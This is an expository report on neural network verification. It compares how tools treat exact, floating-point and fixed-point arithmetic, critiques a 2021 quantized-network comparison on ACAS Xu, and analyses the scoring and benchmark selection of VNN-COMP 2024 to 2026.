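# Comparing formal verification tools for neural networks: benchmarks, competitions and differences in arithmetic

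## What a neural network verifier decides, and in which arithmetic

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as it should on every input in a given range. Unlike testing, a proof covers even the inputs that nobody will ever try, so interest is strongest in safety-critical uses such as aircraft and cars. A neural network verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, or for an input on which the network misbehaves. Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools in the latest edition.

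Comparing neural network verifiers makes sense only if they solve the same problem, which is hard to ensure. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, with no rounding. The program that runs the network stores numbers in 32 bits or fewer and rounds its results, and some verifiers model that arithmetic instead. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers about the same network and each be correct for the arithmetic it models.

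### Queries and verdicts

A verification query consists of a network f, a region of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) states the question as whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for all x, where P describes the region and Q the condition. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, the networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, such as distance and speed, and selects one of five advisories. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For this property, P restricts the five measurements to intervals, and Q excludes that advisory. Another common property, local robustness, requires every input within a small distance of a given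 image to get the same class as that image.

A counterexample is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. In VNN-COMP, an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The network comes in the ONNX file format and the property in the VNN-LIB format.

The VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property. For robustness, a violation is an input in the region that the network assigns to any of the other classes. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable when some input makes all its assertions true at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. In results tables, SAT therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while UNSAT means that the property holds.

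A verifier may also stop without a verdict. It can report "unknown", run out of time or crash, and VNN-COMP gives no points for any of these. A small network shows where "unknown" comes from. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, use this one:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4x2)

Here ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.8, x2 lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the output must be at least 2.51. A simple verifier passes these intervals through the network one operation at a time. The term 2x1 − 3x2 lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so its ReLU contributes at least 0. The term x1 + 4x2 is at least 2.5. The verifier can therefore show only that the output is at least 2.5, so it reports "unknown". The property does hold, because the true minimum is 2.55. The interval method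 misses this because it takes the worst case of each term separately, and no single input produces both worst cases.

Splitting the region at x2 = 0.46 fixes this. Below the split, 2x1 − 3x2 is at least 0.02, so the output is at least 2.52. Above it, x1 + 4x2 alone is at least 2.54. Both parts pass, so the verifier can report that the property holds. This method is called branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2026 combine it with tighter bounds, which track linear functions instead of the plain intervals used in this example.

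### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports "holds" for a property that fails. The interval method above is sound because its lower bound is never too high. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is also sound. A verifier is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. The developers of PyRAT, a French tool, claim this for networks built from ReLUs in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property. The original runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP 2026 allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance, so even a complete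 tool could time out.

Both terms are relative to a mathematical model of the network. A verifier that is sound for the real-valued function can report "holds" for a network whose running program breaks the property. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls the robustness version of this a false certificate. Murray also separates rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the verifier's own calculation. A verifier that computes the bound 2.52 in floating point may round it upwards and give a bound that is too high. Exact fractions solve the verifier's rounding problem, as does interval arithmetic that always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but neither addresses rounding in the network.

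### Three arithmetics for one network

A network file describes a graph of operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. The function this graph computes depends on the kind of numbers used to evaluate it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in a framework for the Lean proof assistant, where the same graph can run over the exact reals, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals.

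Over the reals there is no rounding and no largest number, and the order of additions is irrelevant. This is the exact-arithmetic model.

Floating point stores a number as a significand and an exponent, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Every operation rounds its result to a number the format can represent. In the usual model of rounding, the computed result equals the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most u. For the common 32-bit format, u is 2^(−24), about 6 × 10^(−8). The model needs an extra term for results very close to zero, and it fails on overflow, when a result exceeds the largest number in the format and becomes infinite. Subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN, "not a number".

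Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Adding 16,777,216 (which is 2^24), 1 and 1 from left to right in 32-bit floating point gives 16,777,216, because the available numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart and each addition of 1 is rounded away. Adding the two 1s first gives the exact answer, 16,777,218. *TAO* (2025), a paper on verifying floating-point networks, derives a bound for such errors. When a program adds n numbers in sequence, the error is at most (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2^-24 for 32-bit numbers. For the three numbers above, the bound is just over 2 and the actual error is 2. For a thousand numbers, the factor is still only about 0.00006. But it multiplies the size of the terms, so when large terms nearly cancel, the small result can be mostly rounding error.

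*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines the order of a sum as a sequence of steps, each of which replaces two of the remaining numbers with their rounded sum. There are 3 such sequences for three numbers and more than 2.5 billion for ten, though many give the same result. An ONNX file does not record which sequence the program uses, so strictly it corresponds to a family of floating-point functions. Software libraries may use a different algorithm for the same convolution from one run to the next, and parallel hardware can also change the order. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that verifying a floating-point network requires knowing the order of all its operations.

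Rounding can break even simple properties. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version can. At x = 15 it gives 0.9375, and at a number about 0.000003 larger it gives roughly 0.93749994. The error comes from the addition in the denominator. Floating-point numbers are further apart above 16 than just below it, so |x| + 1 rounds up by enough to lower the quotient.

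Quantized networks store their weights and intermediate values in few bits, usually as integers or fixed-point numbers. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced. The format ⟨i, f⟩ has i bits for the sign and whole part and f bits for the fraction, so neighbouring numbers differ by 2^(−f). In ⟨5, 3⟩, 3.25 becomes 00011 followed by 010, or 3 + 2/8. As long as nothing overflows, fixed-point additions are exact and their order makes no difference. Multiplications still round, because the product of two fractions has more fractional bits than the format can hold. The range is also narrow, and a sum that leaves it may wrap around from large positive to large negative or stick at the largest available value, depending on the implementation. Because the numbers of bits alone don't determine the results, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) also includes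 a rounding mode and an overflow mode in its definition of a fixed-point arithmetic.

### One input, worked by hand

Sena and colleagues ask whether their small network outputs at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). The region is a single point, so verifying the property amounts to evaluating the network. They choose the format ⟨4, 6⟩, whose numbers are multiples of 1/64. Neither coordinate is a multiple of 1/64, since 0.749 × 64 is 47.936 and 0.498 × 64 is 31.872. Truncation gives 47/64 and 31/64, while rounding to nearest gives 48/64 and 32/64.

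| Inputs | x1 | x2 | ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) | ReLU(x1 + 4x2) | Output | At least 2.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.749 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 2.741 | 2.745 | yes |
| Truncated to 1/64 | 0.734375 | 0.484375 | 0.015625 | 2.671875 | 2.6875 | no |
| Rounded to nearest 1/64 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 | yes |

Sena and colleagues print 2.6867 for the quantized network. This looks like a mistake for 2.6875, which is 172/64, since 2.6867 is not a multiple of 1/64. The last row, which uses rounding to nearest, and the variations below are this report's own calculations.

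All of the error comes from converting the inputs to the format, because the weights are whole numbers and every later step is exact. While both ReLUs are active, the network computes 3x1 + x2, so truncation errors of about 0.0146 in x1 and 0.0136 in x2 lower the output by 0.0575, which is more than the margin of 0.045. In 32-bit floating point, the output stays within a millionth of 2.745, so the property holds.

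The answer also depends on how the threshold is rounded. Since 2.7 × 64 is 172.8, the number 2.7 falls between grid points too. The "no" in the table comes from comparing the output with exactly 2.7. A program that truncates the threshold to the same format compares 2.6875 with 2.6875, and the property holds. Sena and colleagues warn in a footnote that the rounding of constants needs care for this reason. The number of integer bits also matters, because ⟨4, 6⟩ reaches almost to 8, which is ample here, but ⟨2, 6⟩ stops just short of 2. With rounding to nearest and wrap-around in ⟨2, 6⟩, 4x2 = 2 becomes −2, the sum x1 + 4x2 becomes −1.25, its ReLU returns 0, and the output is 0 instead of 2.75.

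The example is tiny and its margin is thin, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that the verdict can depend on details that appear in neither the network nor the property. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) cites an earlier construction of the same kind, a network that satisfies or violates its specification depending on the precision. The first version of VNN-LIB had no way to specify a query's numeric types, whereas version 2.0 requires one for every input and output. An author who chooses the type "real" allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may not hold for the running program. Choosing a 32-bit type fixes the number format but leaves the order of operations unspecified, because ONNX still has no formal semantics, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge.

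### What a comparison reports

Comparisons of verifiers usually report how many instances each tool solved, how long it took and how many of its answers were wrong. In VNN-COMP 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances in the main track, 1,982 of them UNSAT and 1,182 SAT, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect. These figures mean little unless every tool gets the same networks, properties and time limits, on comparable machines; VNN-COMP lets each team choose among cloud machines of equal cost. The verdicts must also refer to the same arithmetic, including the rounding and overflow rules. If one tool works over the reals and another over truncated multiples of 1/64, they will give different answers for the input above even if each is correct in its own arithmetic, and a table of wrong answers would have to count one of those answers as wrong.

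## A 2021 comparison that shows the problem

Sena and colleagues, whose small network was the example above, built a verifier for fixed-point networks using ESBMC, a program that searches C code for errors. In 2021 they compared it with Marabou and Neurify, two tools that work over the real numbers. Their verifier solved all 45 instances, took much less time than Marabou, and was about as fast as Neurify when both used a single thread. *QNNVerifier* (2021), which presents the released tool, repeats this result.

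The authors knew that the tools faced different problems. In slides from February 2022, they wrote "this is not an equal contest!" but called the result useful in qualitative terms. Four groups had already published methods for quantized networks, but the authors judged that none provided reliable code for repeating the experiments. They therefore chose the two exact-arithmetic tools they considered most popular. Both already ran on the ACAS Xu networks, so the authors could use the developers' own code.

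### ACAS Xu and its first property

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) describes the origin of the ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had computed a score for every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for practical flight hardware. Julian and colleagues compressed the table into 45 networks that take up 2.4 megabytes. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs are the scores for the advisories.

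Sena's 2021 master's dissertation, *Automated Verification and Refutation of Quantized Neural Networks*, contains the same comparison and gives these networks six hidden layers of 300 neurons each. This looks like a mistake for 300 neurons in total. With six layers of 50, each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and 45 networks at four bytes per number take 2.4 megabytes, the size Jia and Rinard report. Layers of 300 would take about 82 megabytes.

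Katz and colleagues, who built Marabou's predecessor Reluplex, proposed ten safety properties for the networks. Property 1 concerns a distant and much slower intruder. It applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. Bearing and heading can take any value. The property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not exceed 1,500, but it does not specify which advisory should be selected.

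Sena and colleagues used only this property, because it caused the fewest timeouts in the two baseline tools. It applies to all 45 networks, which gave them 45 instances.

### How the three tools work

Marabou writes the network as linear equations plus one condition for each ReLU, and adds the requirement that the output violate the property. It uses a variant of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to search for values that satisfy the equations, then tries to repair any ReLU conditions those values break. If the repairs fail, Marabou splits a ReLU into its two cases, zero and positive, and continues with each. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 combinations of cases, so the running time depends on how many of them Marabou can avoid checking.

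Neurify bounds each neuron by linear formulas in the inputs. In the small network of the previous section, plain intervals gave an output of at least 2.5, which was too low to prove the bound of 2.51. Neurify does better because z = 2x1 − 3x2 lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and ReLU(z) is at least z/2. The output is therefore at least (x1 − 1.5x2) + (x1 + 4x2) = 2x1 + 2.5x2. Since x1 is at least 0.7 and x2 at least 0.45, the output is at least 2.525, which proves the property without splitting. When these linear bounds are too loose, Neurify splits a ReLU and solves a linear problem for each case.

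The authors may not have run Neurify. Their footnote for its code links to the repository of ReluVal, an earlier verifier from the same group that splits the input region instead of the ReLUs.

Both baselines model exact arithmetic but do their own calculations in floating point. According to Jia and Rinard, Reluplex occasionally reported false counterexamples for this reason.

The fixed-point method first turns the network into a C program that accepts any input in the allowed region and ends with an assertion that the property holds. Special routines carry out each addition and multiplication in fixed-point arithmetic. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, then computes an interval for every intermediate value, and the authors add these intervals to the program as assumptions. ESBMC translates the result into a logical formula over bits, and an SMT solver searches for an input that makes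 the assertion fail. The authors chose Yices, which was the fastest solver in their trials and which they call the best for such formulas, citing SMT-COMP.

### The results

| Tool | Arithmetic | Property holds | Timed out | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | fixed point, ⟨28, 4⟩ | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Neurify | real numbers | 45 | 0 | up to 22, then 1 |
| Marabou | real numbers | 32 | 13 | not stated |

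All 13 of Marabou's timeouts occurred on the 20 networks for the four longest times until loss of vertical separation. The authors do not give a time limit for Marabou. They generally ran ESBMC without time or memory limits, and they attribute all timeouts in their experiments to excessive memory use. A "timeout" may therefore mean that Marabou used up the machine's 128 gigabytes of memory.

The released version of Neurify used up to 22 processors and beat ESBMC on most of the networks. To make the comparison fairer, the 2021 study modified Neurify to use one thread. ESBMC was then faster on 24 of the 45 networks. The modified code has been published.

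### Nothing tested the search for violations

All 122 verdicts in the table are "holds", so a program that printed "holds" without looking at the network would have matched every one. The comparison therefore measures how fast the tools prove a true property, but not how well they find violations. These tasks are quite different because a proof has to cover the whole region, while a single input is enough to show a violation, and a few random guesses may find one.

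ESBMC can find violations. In the paper's other experiments, on iris flower measurements and tiny images of vowels, it produced counterexamples that were confirmed in MATLAB. Those experiments did not include Marabou or Neurify.

Quantized ACAS Xu networks can support a wider test. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) tried ten properties on quantized versions of all 45 networks and kept the 55 network-property pairs for which the proof succeeded. The property holds in all of these cases too, but here the selection is justified because the study examines whether flipped bits in a network can break a property that held before.

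The agreement between ESBMC and Neurify on all 45 networks is also weak evidence about the effect of rounding. If the highest score in the region is far below 1,500, even crude arithmetic will give the right verdict. The paper does not report how close the scores come to this limit.

### What four fractional bits leave of the problem

Ruling out overflow required 28 of the 32 bits in ⟨28, 4⟩ for the sign and whole part. Frama-C's interval analysis gave an upper bound of 72,142,560 on the output of any neuron, which takes 27 bits plus a sign. Interval analysis tends to overestimate, so the true values may be much smaller. Only four bits were left for the fraction, so values could be represented only in steps of 1/16.

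The program converts every weight, bias and input to this format. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.0625 or 0.125, depending on the rounding, and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0. Small products also become 0. For example, 3/16 times 2/16 is 6/256, which is less than half a step. The paper does not report how closely the 45 converted networks match the originals.

The effect on the inputs may be even larger. ACAS Xu networks normally take rescaled measurements, and in that form the region of property 1 is small:

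| Input | Rescaled range | Multiples of 1/16 in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.6 to 0.6799 | 1 |
| Bearing | −0.5 to 0.5 | 17 |
| Heading | −0.5 to 0.5 | 17 |
| Own speed | 0.45 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Intruder's speed | −0.5 to −0.45 | 1 |

If the program uses these ranges, the region contains 1 × 17 × 17 × 1 × 1 = 289 inputs. If it instead picks a number from the range and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/16, some inputs land just outside the region and the total rises to 2,312. In both cases, running the network on every input would show almost instantly whether the property holds. Jia and Rinard did this for another ACAS Xu property, on networks they had trained themselves. Checking the 60 inputs in their region took 0.002 seconds, and evaluating all 860,672 points of their grid took less than a second. ReluVal, which has to cover a continuous region, took 171 seconds on the larger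 of their two networks.

Jia and Rinard built the coarse grid into their deployed network, which begins with a layer that rounds the inputs. They chose the grid to include every point of the original table, which has 41 values for each angle, 9 degrees apart. With steps of 1/16, the rescaled angles would be 22.5 degrees apart.

The published descriptions do not make clear whether the fixed-point program received normalised inputs or inputs in their original units. Sena states that the framework first normalises inputs to between 0 and 1, which would give 578 points for this region. However, an example in *QNNVerifier* shows ACAS Xu ranges in their original units. In those units, the region contains more than 600 trillion multiples of 1/16, far too many to enumerate. The bound of 72 million is consistent with either case, since it could come from large raw inputs or from small inputs whose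 interval bounds grow about fourteenfold in each of seven layers.

If the inputs are in original units, a different problem arises, because the networks were trained on rescaled inputs. If the program rescales them in ⟨28, 4⟩, the results are again multiples of 1/16, and the first layer can receive at most a few thousand different inputs. If the rescaling is built into the first layer's weights, the weights for distance shrink by a factor of about 60,000 and almost certainly round to zero, so distance has no effect on the output. Without any rescaling, the network receives numbers far outside the range it was trained on. The figure of 289 therefore depends on which reading is correct, but under each of them ESBMC solved a very different problem from the one given to Marabou and Neurify.

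ESBMC took almost the same time on every network. The authors attribute this to its efficient formulas, but a small set of inputs could have the same effect. It would also make the tie with Neurify less surprising, since the authors note in their slides that quantization moves verification from NP to PSPACE-hard, a class of problems believed to be harder. Testing the same networks with more fractional bits would have checked this explanation. With eight bits instead of four, the region in the table above would contain about 234 million points. The authors varied the number of bits only on the flower and vowel networks, where some verdicts changed with it.

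*QEBVerif* (2022), which bounds the error that quantization introduces, used the same networks with finer inputs and far fewer bits. It gave inputs eight fractional bits and used separate formats for weights and hidden values. The weights had 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits, and all but two of the bits in each weight were fractional. The 6-bit weights therefore had steps of 1/16, the same as the 32-bit numbers in the 2021 comparison.

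### What the clock measured

The paper states that all its times are CPU times, which add up the work of every core. Spreading a calculation over 22 processors doesn't reduce its CPU time and usually increases it slightly. Yet the paper reports that Neurify ran faster with many threads, and the time axis of its plots runs to about 10 seconds with many threads and about 100 with one. Such a difference fits wall-clock time. The system call used, *times*, provides both measures, so they could easily have been mixed up. This doubt doesn't affect the single-threaded result, because the two measures nearly coincide for one thread with little waiting.

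The time taken by the interval analysis matters more. Frama-C processed the programs before ESBMC ran, and the paper does not state whether its reported times include that step. It describes the programs as already annotated and the results as coming from runs of ESBMC, which suggests that the times leave it out. In the paper's tests on the flower and vowel networks, Frama-C's intervals made ESBMC up to 100 times faster when the property held and made no visible difference when it failed. The property holds in all 45 ACAS Xu instances. Neurify's reported times include computing bounds on neurons, which takes up much of its running time. If ESBMC's times exclude Frama-C, the count of 24 out of 45 favours ESBMC by an unknown amount.

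### The authors' defence

Sena and colleagues aim to show that their method is at least as efficient as the two baselines, Marabou and Neurify. They also argue that its results are more valuable, because ESBMC checks the implementation, such as the program that would run on an autonomous aircraft, while the baselines prove properties of an abstract function. This argument is sound in principle, since a proof over the real numbers would have missed the fixed-point program's failure in the example worked by hand above.

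But ESBMC's guarantee covers only a program that uses ⟨28, 4⟩ with the same rounding and arithmetic routines. The 2021 paper uses this format to fit Frama-C's bound into 32 bits, and it cites no aircraft system that uses the format. If the deployed program computes in 32-bit floating point, ESBMC's proof for ⟨28, 4⟩ does not cover it, and neither do the proofs from Marabou and Neurify. A proof over the real numbers may even be closer to that program than ESBMC's, since 32-bit floating point represents a weight of 0.03 almost exactly, while ⟨28, 4⟩ turns it into zero. The defence would be stronger with evidence that the fixed-point networks still give good advice, because then someone might have a reason to deploy them.

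### The baselines since 2021

Other verifiers for exact arithmetic existed even then, besides Marabou and Neurify. In August 2021, Jia and Rinard cited one by Bak and colleagues that could analyse properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes per case. The plot for Marabou in the 2021 comparison extends to 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours. In an early edition of VNN-COMP, some tools took less than a second on some ACAS Xu instances, so the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time to keep it from distorting the results.

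ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in the competition. Kaulen and colleagues rank seven tools for 2025, and neither Marabou nor Neurify is among them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds as Neurify did, but it optimises them and computes them on graphics processors. nnenum, whose team Bak supervises, also ran on ACAS Xu that year and finished sixth overall.

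## The case for comparing tools in exact arithmetic on shared benchmarks

The tools in the 2021 comparison verified different functions. Most researchers avoid this by treating every network as a function over the real numbers and running all tools on the same files. They rarely argue for this choice, though there are good reasons for it. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) studies real-valued networks and notes that the literature typically does the same. Ladner and colleagues write that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic.

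### One function for every machine

Over the real numbers, a network file defines one function, so whether a property holds does not depend on which processor or software library runs the network. If two verifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. In finite precision, the same file corresponds to many functions, and a verdict about one of them may no longer hold after a software update. The VNN-COMP organisers ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another.

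Real arithmetic also lets a verifier simplify formulas, as when Neurify's method collected the terms for the small network from the first section into 2x1 + 2.5x2. Linear-bound methods repeat this simplification layer by layer, from the output back to the input, until one formula in the inputs bounds the network's output. Branch and bound then splits the region or individual ReLUs only where this formula is too loose. In floating point, simplifying a formula can change its result, so a verifier for floating-point networks must allow for error at each step or model every rounding.

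These methods now work on large networks. The VGGNet16 benchmark in VNN-COMP uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The benchmark's 18 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes per property.

Real arithmetic defines the right answer, but the verifiers calculate in floating point, so their proofs over the reals are reliable only if they control rounding errors. α,β-CROWN's developers list 32-bit and 64-bit versions of their tool. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound under floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which it can also use.

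Finally, comparing tools in exact arithmetic lets very different tools take part. The 2026 entries include linear-bound methods, tools that enclose all possible values of a layer in a geometric shape, a tool built like an SMT solver, and one that mostly samples inputs. None of their developers had to implement a particular processor's rounding to enter.

### From a friendly exchange to a ranking

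According to the VNN-COMP website, the competition grew out of a 2019 symposium on neural network verification. The first edition followed in 2020. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two tools, called the 2020 edition friendly because the organisers did not rank the tools. The edition's main purpose was to standardise and share benchmarks.

VNN-COMP introduced standard file formats and hardware in 2021, and a common counterexample format and automated evaluation in 2022. The organisers raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022. The next large change came in 2024, when they first divided the benchmarks into a regular and an extended track (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Unlike earlier rules, the 2024 rules gave no bonus for speed.

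The competition has grown quickly. In 2024, eight teams competed on 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in total.

### What the file formats can express

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the format for properties, was a small part of SMT-LIB, the language of SMT solvers. This made it easy to read, but it lacked a precise grammar and a standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files.

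VNN-LIB 1.0 also limited the properties that benchmark authors could state, and some of them changed their networks to get around this. LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft, checks whether a network's output stays close to a linear function of its input. The format could not relate outputs to inputs in this way, so LinearizeNN adds a connection that copies the inputs into the output. The property in ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, needs sines and cosines, which the format did not have, so the benchmark builds that part of the property into the network.

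VNN-LIB's developers asked for comments on version 2.0 in July 2025 and announced its release that December on vnn-list, the field's mailing list. The new version has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations, as well as properties that involve several networks. The developers also supplied parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In VNN-COMP 2026, every regular benchmark came in both the old and new versions. Four of the six extended benchmarks existed only in version 2.0, and two to five tools scored on each.

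Version 2.0 requires numeric types, so a benchmark author can declare that a property concerns the real numbers instead of leaving this to convention. In 2026, tools that did not support a construct used the version 1.0 file instead, which has no numeric types. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

### Machines, time limits and points

The organisers run all tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team chooses one of three types at equal cost:

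| Virtual processor cores | Memory | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 GB | none |
| 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |

In 2024, four of the eight tools ran on the 32-core machine with a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the thirteen did, and the other three used the 64-core machine.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance. The limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours, such as 100 instances of 3.6 minutes or six instances of an hour. This cap explains the short time limit for ACAS Xu, which has 186 instances. The organisers do not enforce the cap strictly, since in 2026 the limits totalled 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf. They also measure how long each tool takes to start, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026, and adjust its time limits to compensate.

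A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout, crash or "unknown". For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by those of the best tool and multiply by 100. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

SoundnessBench, whose authors hide counterexamples that are hard to find, provides a small example. It had 60 instances in 2026, and these four tools show how the rules work:

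| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 53 | 0 | 530 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 59 | 1 | 590 − 150 = 440 | 440 / 530 = 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 21 | 0 | 210 | 210 / 530 = 39.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 8 | 270 − 1,200 = −930 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved six more instances than Vibecheck but lost the benchmark through one wrong answer. In general, one error cancels 15 correct answers, so a tool gains points only if more than 93.75% of its answers are correct. On safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 instances about classifying sentences, nnenum was right 841 times and wrong 54 times, an accuracy of 94.0%. It earned 310 points. SobolBox gave only 203 correct answers, but none was wrong, and it earned 2,030. Such a heavy penalty makes sense for tools whose purpose is to give guarantees. It has a floor, however, because a negative total counts as zero. Once a tool has reached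 zero on a benchmark, further wrong answers cost it nothing.

Scaling every benchmark to 100 prevents those with many instances from dominating the total, but it also gives individual instances very unequal weight. Cersyve, a benchmark about control systems, has only 12 instances, so each counts at least 90 times as much as one in safeNLP. Because the scale depends on the best tool's result, a tool can also score 100 without solving every instance, as α,β-CROWN did in traffic sign recognition after solving 36 of 45.

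Ladner and colleagues still describe the goal as comparing tools by scalability and speed. But without a time bonus, a tool scores the same for an answer after one second as for one just before the time limit, so speed helps only when it lets the tool finish more instances in time.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

The ranking for the regular track has changed a good deal below first place:

| Tool | Place 2024 | Place 2025 (score out of 1,600) | Place 2026 (score out of 2,400) |
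|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 (1,566.9) | 1 (2,344.0) |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 (2,278.6) |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 (1,228.4) | 3 (1,813.6) |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 (1,430.2) | 4 (1,725.5) |
| NNV | 5 | 5 (796.4) | 5 (1,149.5) |
| CORA | 7 | 4 (987.2) | 6 (1,055.5) |
| Bright | – | – | 7 (1,000.5) |
| n2v | – | – | 8 (984.5) |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9 (665.3) |
| ACT | – | – | 10 (650.3) |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 (740.3) | 11 (489.3) |
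| SobolBox | – | 7 (593.3) | 12 (450.8) |
| Agate | – | – | 13 (0) |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – |
| NeVer2 | 6 | – | – |

Kaulen and colleagues obtained these 2025 scores with the stricter of two checks on counterexamples. With the other check, NNV and nnenum swap places.

α,β-CROWN has won every ranked edition. Its developers already called it the winner of 2021 to 2025 in slides for Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, a method that speeds up its branch and bound. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the extended track α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

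A tool's total score depends heavily on how many benchmarks it can run. Bright, which supports only certain ReLU networks, averaged 91 points on the 11 regular benchmarks it entered and finished seventh. NNV averaged about 60 points on 19 benchmarks and finished fifth. Someone whose network Bright supports would therefore learn little from its rank.

In 2026, the organisers kept the scoring rules but accepted VNN-LIB 2.0, tightened their check of counterexamples, and published the evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers. Publishing the platform also saves money, since a tool that timed out on every regular instance would occupy a rented machine for 132 hours.

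### Competitors choose the benchmarks

Shared benchmarks make a comparison fair only if their selection does not favour anyone, and in VNN-COMP the competitors have a large influence on the selection. Anyone can propose a benchmark, but only the teams that enter tools vote on them. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed at least seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. Six of the nine people who wrote up that year's results belong to teams that entered tools.

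Judging roughly from the scores, this did not decide first place. α,β-CROWN missed the maximum by 56 points, all of them on three of its own team's benchmarks: ViT (a set of vision transformers), SoundnessBench and TinyImageNet. It scored 100 on each of the 17 benchmarks that its team did not propose. Vibecheck can have scored at most 1,646 out of 1,700 on those, so α,β-CROWN would have won without its own team's benchmarks too. This could still have affected the lower places, where a single benchmark can decide the order. CORA and Bright, for example, were 55 points apart.

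Some teams also use a verifier to decide which instances go into a benchmark. To make the CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks harder, α,β-CROWN's developers removed every image from these two sets of photographs that they could verify with CROWN, the method their tool grew out of. The benchmarks became harder for α,β-CROWN too, but other tools get no credit for the removed images, and the results don't show whether those images would have been hard for a method unlike CROWN. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN proved 139 instances, while SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and an improved version of it without branch and bound, proved none.

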